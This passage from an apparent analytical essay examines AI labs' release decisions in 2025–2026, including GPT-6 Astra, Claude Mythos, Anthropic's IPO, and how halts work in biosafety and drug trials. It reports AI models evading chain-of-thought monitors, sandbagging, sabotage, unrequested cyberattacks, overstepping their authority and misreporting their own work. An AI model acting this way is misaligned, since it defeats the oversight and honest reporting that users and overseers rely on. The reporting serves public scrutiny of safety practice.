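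On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to clarify its claims about alignment and expand the list of limitations. One prominent result also differed between announcements two days apart. On 1 September OpenAI put the rate at which Sol went after forbidden targets in the simulated Hugging Face test at 56 per cent. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gave 48 per cent for what appears to be the same test. OpenAI may have rerun the test or counted failures differently. Astra's rate was zero in both announcements, so the conclusion stands, but the gap is a reason to treat such percentages as approximate.

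OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then makes its recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. For training runs, OpenAI proposed in its September guidelines on safety cases that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all give approval, and that dissenting views should be recorded. The blogger Zvi would add the board and some technical staff, so that approval does not depend on a single layer of management.

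Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. A rollout this quick can reveal a broken filter or too many false alarms, but it is less likely to reveal an attacker who may spend weeks learning what a model will do.

Monitoring therefore has to continue after launch. OpenAI monitors every external use of Astra in which the model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who connect their own software to Astra, the task simply stops.

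OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. These tests don't show how Astra tends to behave without such instructions. Even so, OpenAI was relying more on monitoring while its models were getting better at evading it.

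### Between full release and none

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It published smaller versions first and the full model nine months later. OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases, because it had published the weights. Companies that keep a model on their own computers can combine several kinds of restrictions and change them later.

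| Option | How it limits harm | How it can fail | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | Only vetted organisations can use the model or a dangerous feature | An intruder steals a partner's account, or an employee misuses it | Sales to everyone else |
| Reduced capabilities | Training leaves out or suppresses a dangerous skill | Users find a way to bring the skill back | Weaker performance on related legitimate work |
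| Stronger filters | Separate programs block dangerous exchanges | Attackers find new jailbreaks | Computing power, and customers annoyed by false alarms |
| Hosted access | Users send requests but never receive the weights | A thief takes the weights, or a competitor trains a copy on the model's answers | Customers who need to run the model themselves |

The restrictions can also vary by customer. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. For Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to relax the cybersecurity refusals only for a small, separately approved group. This lets a hospital's security team do work that a stranger cannot, but the company has to know who the customer is, and a careful criminal will try to look like an ordinary customer.

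### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without having determined whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards off scored 63 per cent. The trial was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42 per cent, and Anthropic released that model the same day as Opus 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

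Under the policy then in force, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, were responsible for the decision. They could have delayed the launch until better tests showed whether Opus 4 was over the threshold, or kept the old safeguards because nobody had shown that it was. Anthropic instead released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and said it might relax them if later evidence showed they were unnecessary.

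The commercial cost was modest. Customers could use the model for everything except a narrow range of weapons questions, though Anthropic had to pay for tighter security and for running filters on the traffic. In February 2025 its researchers had reported that a prototype of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The prototype refused only slightly more harmless requests but added almost 24 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model.

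The release of Opus 4 set a useful precedent, but the case was unusually easy. Very few paying customers need help with biological weapons, so a filter can block nearly all such requests without spoiling the product.

### Claude Mythos Preview, for partners only

Cybersecurity is harder to filter because an engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it start with the same request. A filter strict enough to stop the criminal would also stop much of the engineer's work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs, according to a BBC report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

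Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model only to a group of large technology companies and organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had tools of similar power. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the company's leaders used their own judgement. Outsiders don't know which of them made the decision.

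Anthropic temporarily gave up sales of its strongest model to most of its customers and promised the partners up to $100 million in free use. In return it got a great deal of publicity, because a company's claim that its product is too powerful to sell is unusually effective advertising. The claim could still be true, and the partners could check it by testing the model on their own software.

Anthropic released a version of the model to the public several months later. The delay gave defenders time to repair flaws and Anthropic time to improve its filters. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders repaired in those months, because finding a flaw is often quicker than updating every affected computer.

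### GPT-6 Astra without its full hacking skills

OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra five months after Mythos Preview. It released Astra widely but restricted its cybersecurity capabilities, rather than keeping the whole model from the public, as Anthropic had done, or continuing to delay it. Ordinary customers got a model that refuses advanced hacking work, while a small group of "alpha testers" got the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

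Formally, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or his delegate. The evidence available to the company included Astra's Critical rating, its better resistance to jailbreaks and its good behaviour in simulations of the Hugging Face test. The choice was riskier than Anthropic's in April because far more people could look for ways around the filters.

Restricting its best product was also costly for OpenAI, because it especially wanted to win the defensive cybersecurity market. Fortune reported that the company regarded this market as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. OpenAI also warned ordinary customers that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Some of the lost sales may only have been postponed, since OpenAI announced a specialised product, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

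The UK's AISI published less favourable results on 28 September. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, Astra carried out one kind of attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent.

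OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. Its results and AISI's can both be correct, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI built its test around the failure it had just suffered at Hugging Face, and a model can become less prone to the failure its developer has studied while becoming more prone to another. The system card already had a section on AISI's alignment tests at launch, so OpenAI probably knew of at least some of these findings when it decided to release the model. If so, it was relying on the filters and monitoring to make up for the problems AISI had found.

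### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back

On the day AISI published its results, OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The new model wrote better and could complete more difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

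Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had nonetheless become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

These failures are related to persistence, which customers want. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a company's billing software but lacks a password. A model that gives up too easily will stop there, while one that is too determined may find a colleague's password in an old file, use it, and report that the repair went smoothly. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain called the first fault "laziness" and said there was a trade-off between avoiding it and staying within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than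 earlier models. Training that mainly rewards finished tasks can teach a model both to persist and to overstep.

Jain explained the decision in public, but Altman had the final say. According to Zvi, Altman told CNBC that it was a normal product decision because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI could have sold GPT-6.1 Astra without access to outside tools, or only to a few partners, but these restrictions would have removed much of an agent's value. A model that might misreport its own work would also have been hard to sell to anyone. OpenAI gave up the launch and chose to train again, hoping to keep much of the underlying work by reusing the base model, the product of the first stage of training.

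The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference, which the company had often used to introduce products, began the next day. But customers already had three new models. GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A spokesperson said more models would follow soon.

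### A strong gate or a convenient one

There is a good case that the shelving shows a strong release gate. OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and its leaders accepted the result even though the model was a flagship close to launch and no outside body forced them to. The faults also had little to do with the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework, so the company could easily have treated them as defects to fix after release. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the BBC that the decision was a welcome sign that OpenAI took safety seriously, and that independent regulators should check such decisions too.

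A sceptic would answer that OpenAI gave up very little. An agent that oversteps and then misreports its work is both unsafe and a poor product, and customers would have complained. OpenAI already had models on sale that were newer than the ones most of its customers were used to. It was also under intense scrutiny for break-ins by its own agents, so a failed launch would have been unusually damaging. On this view, Altman's description of the decision as normal is accurate, and the case is little guide to what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted.

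The release of GPT-6.2 Astra gives the sceptic more support. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. At the time, Anthropic was days from its stock market debut and OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to the system card passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

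OpenAI may have judged that the fault was much milder this time. It disclosed the problem, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". It also strengthened its monitoring before the launch. But outsiders cannot learn what the standard is from a general statement that one model met it and another did not. If OpenAI published results for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests of honesty and scope, outsiders could see whether the model had improved or the standard had dropped. It would be even better if OpenAI set the passing score before running the tests.

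Good test scores are also becoming weaker evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Outside evaluators also disagreed about its abilities in biology. Sequitur Research found large improvements where OpenAI's own tests showed little change, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Zvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is speculation, since differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement, but whoever approves a release still has to decide which results to believe.

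OpenAI shelved a planned launch because of its safety staff's findings, so sceptics go too far if they treat the decision as purely for show. The safety review evidently works when the delay is a couple of months and the company has other new models to sell, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen it tested when the company had more to lose.

Even a very strong release gate would not cover models that stay inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants those models to be safe too, but has an "extremely high bar" for the models it ships to users.

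### GPT-4.1, released without a system card

OpenAI published far less evidence for GPT-4.1, a family of models it launched in April 2025. The models came without a system card, although they beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

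OpenAI reasonably argued that a full set of tests may add little if a new model is no more capable than one the company has already tested. But a model that is weaker overall can still be easier to jailbreak or less honest, and the spokesperson asked outsiders to trust the company's conclusion without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have run the tests, but without the card, nobody outside the company could check them.

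OpenAI's practice is now better. Its dated list of publications, *Safety*, includes an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. The card for GPT-6.2 covers both Astra and the cheaper Sol, and includes a change log. OpenAI also volunteers unwelcome findings that a company interested only in selling the model would have left out, such as the decline in its ability to monitor Astra.

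Since GPT-4.1, OpenAI's system cards have not always covered every model it released. For example, the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, though customers could use both. California now requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, which makes it harder to launch a major model without any documentation. But the law leaves much of the detail to the company, so a developer could comply with a far thinner report than the one OpenAI published for Astra.

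## Commercial pressure and the decision to continue

OpenAI lost relatively little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had other new models to sell. Waiting often costs a company much more, and a simple calculation shows why it may go ahead even when a delay would be better for everyone else.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a company could spend two more months testing a model before release. The delay would cost the company *D*, mostly in lost sales, and would reduce the probability of some large loss, *L*, by *p*. The company would bear only a share *s* of that loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. If it considers only its own finances, it will delay when

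*s* × *p* × *L* > *D*.

In a purely illustrative case, *D* is $200 million, *p* is 1 percentage point, *L* is $50 billion and *s* is 5 per cent. The delay lowers the expected loss by $500 million, well over the $200 million it costs. But the company's share of that saving is only $25 million, so it releases the model. Waiting would make financial sense for the company only if it bore more than 40 per cent of the loss.

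If there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will create the same risk anyway, the delay helps only in the other 20 per cent of cases, and its value to everyone falls to $100 million. A delay by one company alone then costs more than it saves, even if that company gives strangers' losses the same weight as its own. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of a rival creating the risk were below 60 per cent.

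| Who waits, and whose losses count | Expected loss avoided | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One company, counting only its own losses | $25 million | $200 million |
| One company, counting everyone's losses | $500 million | $200 million |
| One company, counting everyone's losses, with an 80% chance that a rival creates the risk anyway | $100 million | $200 million |
| Both companies, counting everyone's losses | $500 million | Up to $400 million |

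Each company can therefore be right that waiting alone is not worth it, although both should wait if they can agree to. The joint delay would probably cost less than $400 million, because much of what a company loses by waiting alone is customers who go to its rival. Society does not lose those sales, so including them in *D* overstates the social cost of a delay. However, *D* also leaves out what users would have gained from having the better model sooner, which understates that cost.

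### Reputation, liability and other omissions

A company's share of the losses from an accident can vary, partly because customers who hear of it can leave even if no court finds the company liable. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and finances.

Liability can also raise the share of a loss that a company bears, often long after the decision. Syngenta launched Viptera maize without Chinese approval and later paid $1.51 billion to settle farmers' claims. A start-up worth $100 million could cover at most 0.2 per cent of a $50 billion loss, whereas a company worth $1 trillion could in principle cover all of it. How much of such a loss the largest AI companies would bear therefore depends less on their wealth than on whether anyone can prove that they caused it.

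Insurers might also have encouraged caution by charging careless companies more. But Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity "or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News. An uninsured company bears its own share of the loss, but has no insurer inspecting its safeguards.

Regulators can deter a release with fines or forbid it. They can also make rivals wait at the same time, which no company can do alone. Pressure from staff may go either way, because researchers who think a release is reckless may resign, while colleagues with shares may want it to go ahead.

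The hardest number to estimate is *p*. A finance department can estimate the cost of a missed launch, but nobody can show whether two more months of testing would cut the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point or by 0.1. A manager who wants to launch can therefore choose the lower figure without saying anything provably false. Responsibility can also be split among so many parties that none has a reason to act, as happened when several bodies argued over who would pay for Pirbright's drains.

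### Drug projects that continue too long

The people inside a company have their own reasons to continue a project, which the calculation omits because it treats the company as a single decision-maker. Drug development is a useful place to look for these reasons because the company itself pays most of the cost when a weak drug fails.

In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), the economists Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that public companies took into human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dosage, and Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works. Young companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

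Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to give it up. Unlike an established company, a single-product company may have no other project to move its staff to. The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash. That fits the explanation, because a company short of money has to convince new investors before it can pay for another trial. Inexperience may explain some of the poor results, but it does not so easily explain why more cash made them worse.

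Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, while Google also has advertising and cloud computing, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI each have several models and can drop one, much as an established drug company can drop one drug, but they cannot drop frontier AI altogether and keep anything like their present business. If the comparison holds, they should find it much easier to hold back a single model than to slow down the whole series.

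In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (2015), Peck, Lendrem and colleagues looked for explanations in incentives and human behaviour as well as in science. A team can report a success at the end of the year if it moves its drug to the next phase, but may have to look for new work if it proves the drug useless. It can nearly always use disappointing data to justify another trial in a different group of patients. A manager who stops a project never finds out whether it would have worked, so colleagues can go on believing that it would.

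AstraZeneca tried to change these incentives after reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010. It put less emphasis on the number of drugs it advanced and more on the evidence for each one. Teams had to make a case on five points: the biological target, whether the drug reached the right tissue, its safety, the choice of patients and the commercial prospects. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reported that 19 per cent of drug candidates completed Phase III successfully in 2012–2016, up from 4 per cent in 2005–2010.

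AstraZeneca reported these results about itself, and it changed its research in other ways during the same years, so the criteria may explain only part of the improvement. A company can also raise its success rate by avoiding difficult diseases. Still, the improvement is large, and it suggests that managers can make it easier to stop projects by changing what they reward.

All three studies concern drugs that failed, and offer little evidence about harm to outsiders. A drug that doesn't work will usually fail a large trial eventually, and investors will lose their money. People inside an AI company probably feel the same pull to continue, but a dangerous AI model may work and sell very well, so they cannot count on commercial failure to stop them.

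### Safety tests before a launch date

The first press reports of hurried safety testing at OpenAI were about GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, Washington Post, 2024) reported that safety staff felt pressed to finish their tests by a launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen. The staff finished the tests in about a week. One person said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

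In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models. It had allowed six months for GPT-4, and one person who tested that model said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources, who may also have been unhappy for other reasons. OpenAI's reply was partly right, since an automated test can finish overnight what once took people weeks. But such a test cannot replace an expert who spends two months discovering something nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's 2025 framework still included this kind of work. OpenAI said at the time that the framework combined expert-led "deep dives" with automated tests that could keep up with more frequent model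 updates.

By 2026, the larger problem was that companies were releasing new models faster than anyone could study the old ones. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do biological work. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that more powerful models become available before such long studies end. Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A six-month study begun at launch would therefore end after the model had lost most of its commercial importance.

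Anthropic has told investors that future models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time. It also warned that models may recognise when they are being tested, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

OpenAI's recent record is mixed. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some training, which companies under pressure to launch seldom do. But its chief research officer told staff in July that the company had shortened its release cycles. In a report carried by KBC, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told the BBC that it was "kind of crazy" for companies to keep developing these capabilities after the summer's incidents. Developers could settle part of the argument about testing by publishing how many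 days their own staff and outside testers had to test the final version of each model.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Two of the leading safety frameworks have allowed a company to relax its own rules in response to a rival's actions. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, reserved this for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act, according to Williams and Freund.

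OpenAI's April 2025 clause requires it to stay more protective than the other developer. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters block 90 per cent. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 95 per cent and still be more protective, though it would let through five times as many dangerous requests as before. That might add little risk if attackers were already using the rival's model, but OpenAI would have to know that the two models were equally useful to them. If other careful companies had the same clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum standard for all of them.

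Such a clause is still more honest than an absolute promise that a company would break under pressure. OpenAI's requirement to acknowledge the change is particularly valuable because outsiders can check whether the company has done so. It is harder for them to check the company's judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and the company would be making that judgement just when a rival was taking its customers.

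Anthropic's current policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at a similar cost. This gives Anthropic a reason to copy cheap improvements, but has much less effect on expensive ones, which companies are most likely to avoid.

### Anthropic's implied promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 removed this language. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry.

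Anthropic was fairly candid about its reasons. It said the old policy had been an "internal forcing function", because staff had to build better filters before they could launch more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But it said test results near the thresholds were often too ambiguous to convince other companies or governments that they should act, and federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

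Some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

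Anthropic's central argument is that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. In terms of the earlier calculation, Anthropic believes that rivals would very likely create the same risk anyway, and that its absence from the frontier would make things worse. The argument is valid if both beliefs are true. But both are convenient for Anthropic, and the second assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would replace it.

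Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They considered the two ways Anthropic could have kept its promise. It could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exception for reckless rivals, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred an open admission that Anthropic might not pause, combined with Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals.

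They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would probably attract more scrutiny, perhaps from regulators, than publishing a Risk Report that finds the danger too high but justifies going ahead. They were not very worried, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

Critics reply that this is too lenient on Anthropic. Some complained that the company let people believe the commitment was binding and never corrected them, and others argued that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic later suggested. Williams and Freund report both objections and add that a company that believes only collective action can work should be campaigning much harder for regulation.

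A pause might also persuade competitors or governments to act, because its cost to the company would make it a credible warning. Anthropic's history offers some support for this, since other developers quickly copied its first policy. But publishing a similar document costs little, and those developers might not have copied a pause that cost them billions of dollars in sales.

Under the new policy, Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and will adopt stronger measures if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. This is a further weakness, because if every developer followed that rule and none had a clear lead, none would adopt stronger measures first. Clear leads are rare. Yeni Şafak reported that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had stayed ahead for long, and that open models trailed closed ones by only about four months.

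Dario Amodei called publicly for a slower pace in September 2026, and a later amendment to the policy confirmed that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but did not require it to. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic promised in its share prospectus to let outside evaluators work inside the company but made the rest of the slowdown depend on the whole industry. He also noted that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

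### Bills that come due before the revenue

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the price closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The listing gave the company money it could use to wait, but also many shareholders who expect it to grow.

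Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. In its filing of 10 November, the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $68 billion, so the company has to grow to cover these payments from revenue, even before it pays salaries.

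Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that failing to meet one obligation could trigger defaults on others and threaten Anthropic's access to computing power. A six-week delay to a new model would therefore reduce expected income while most of the bills stayed the same.

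However, Anthropic is nowhere near running out of money. In October, thezvi calculated that it had about $131 billion on hand, nearly twice the payments due in the coming year, and the listing added to that. It could afford a delay of several weeks or even months. The commitments would matter more in a decision to slow down for years, because many run until 2045 and Anthropic made them expecting rapid growth.

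Competition also means that a company loses revenue by delaying a release. Anthropic cut its Claude Opus prices by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI cut prices to a fifth of their previous level in July. When prices fall this fast, a company earns most from a new model during the few months before others match it. If open models are four months behind, a six-week delay uses up about a third of that time.

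### Shareholders without control

Public investors can't force Anthropic to launch a model. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that the founders' voting power leaves these investors no voice in running the company. That is a fair complaint from an investor's point of view, but the founders' voting power protects managers who want to delay a profitable release.

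Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors a legal defence if they sacrifice profit for safety. They must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But this duty does very little for those people, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

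Investors can still influence the company by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares, which may lead some employees to join a rival. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could cause some investors to value the stock less. Managers who own shares may respond to the price even if no shareholder can vote them out.

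Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, while also competing with it. These partners hold mostly non-voting shares, but Anthropic depends on them for chips, so it has reason to care what they think of a delay.

OpenAI has stayed private so far. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Sam Altman signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Şafak gives a more commercial reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received its rivals and would wait until 2027. Both reasons may be true. Staying private spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price, but the company still has to raise money from investors who expect a return.

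### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus contains unusually specific evidence of the conflict between safety and sales. Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less constrained competitors, and that its success depends largely on having the most capable models. It also acknowledged that capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop and validate protections. By this account, Anthropic has a financial reason to limit its own safeguards, though the statements do not show that it has done so.

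Anthropic disclosed in a filing that about 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue had come from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The violations may not have been dangerous, since customers can also break the rules by using a false identity or reselling access, for example. But stricter enforcement would cost the company significant revenue, and outsiders would not know this without the filing.

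The listing also forced Anthropic to tell investors that its models "have in the past behaved" in misaligned ways, including taking harmful actions that nobody had directed. Securities law discourages companies from describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so this disclosure is stronger evidence than the many warnings about what AI might do one day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a similar admission that Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

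The draft that Reuters saw in September gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said it competed with computing power and staff for limited funds. The nearest available figure is from a separate disclosure, reported by Hindustan Times, that about 6 per cent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work during one sample week in July. The share is small, but it covers only one week and leaves out staff, and some safety work needs little computing power. If Anthropic reported the figure every quarter, investors could see whether it fell before a major launch.

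National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* also found that Anthropic had left the table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing. The company filled it in on 2 November, 17 days before the shares began trading. It also estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed commitment. The table is one of the best guides to how much Anthropic needs its next models to sell. The delay may have an ordinary explanation, such as contracts that were still changing.

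Investors read the risk disclosures and still bought the shares. They may have thought a catastrophe was unlikely, or that selling one company's shares would not prevent it. Anthropic postponed training its next model eleven days after the listing, so public ownership had not made a delay impossible.

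## How work is stopped and restarted

A company that halts dangerous work has to decide what stops, what may continue and what would justify restarting. If the criteria for restarting are vague, work can resume before anyone has fixed the problem. Merial restarted vaccine production at Pirbright in 2007 without meeting a condition of its renewed licence, and live virus soon entered the drains again.

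### The parts of a halt

Suppose an exhaust filter fails its monthly check at a plant that grows engineered bacteria. The failed check triggers a halt. The plant manager has the authority to stop work, and in a well-run company so does the biosafety officer. The halt might cover one room or the whole building. Some work has to be exempt, such as running the fans and destroying the cultures already in the tanks. Before work restarts, a new filter might have to remove a set share of particles on two successive days. Someone has to confirm the result, and an inspector may read a borderline figure differently from a manager who loses money every day the plant is shut.

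The best time to write the restart test is before the halt, when nobody knows how much the delay will cost.

### Stopping a laboratory or a trial

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can stop a project by refusing to renew its approval, or suspend it if the company's rules allow that. During a suspension, staff still have to feed infected animals and freeze or destroy live cultures. The scientist then corrects the protocol or retrains the team, and the committee decides whether work may resume.

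Federal officials can order a halt to work on the most dangerous pathogens. In July 2019 the CDC stopped work on listed pathogens at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, because of failures in how the laboratory decontaminated waste water. The CDC allowed limited work to resume in November and full operations the following March. The laboratory had to satisfy the CDC as well as its own managers, which helps explain why a full restart took about eight months.

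In a clinical trial, an independent data monitoring board can often see results that the company cannot. Patients and company staff may not know who received the real treatment, but the board can find out, so it may be the first to notice that treated patients are doing worse. It compares the results with stopping rules in the trial plan. Suppose the rule is to pause a gene therapy trial if at least two of the first six patients suffer serious liver injury. If the true rate of injury is *q*, the chance of a pause is

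1 − (1 − *q*)⁶ − 6*q*(1 − *q*)⁵.

If the true rate of harm were 10 per cent, which doctors might accept in a fatal disease, the rule would still pause the trial by chance about 11 per cent of the time. If the rate were 40 per cent, the rule would fail to pause the trial about 23 per cent of the time. A stricter rule would miss fewer dangerous treatments but pause more acceptable trials, so the board also uses its judgement.

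A company can reject the board's advice but not a clinical hold, which is an order from the FDA to delay or suspend a trial. The agency can give the order by telephone and must explain it in writing within 30 days. A full hold stops the trial, while a partial hold might let current patients continue but bar new ones. The company sends the FDA a response to each problem and may resume the trial only when the agency says it can.

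How long a trial stays paused can depend on which regulator reviews it. AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine, an engineered cold virus, worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a British volunteer developed an unexplained neurological illness. British regulators let the trial there resume within a week, while the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October. Both regulators were examining the same illness, but the FDA wanted more information before it let the trial resume.

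### Elevidys in July 2025

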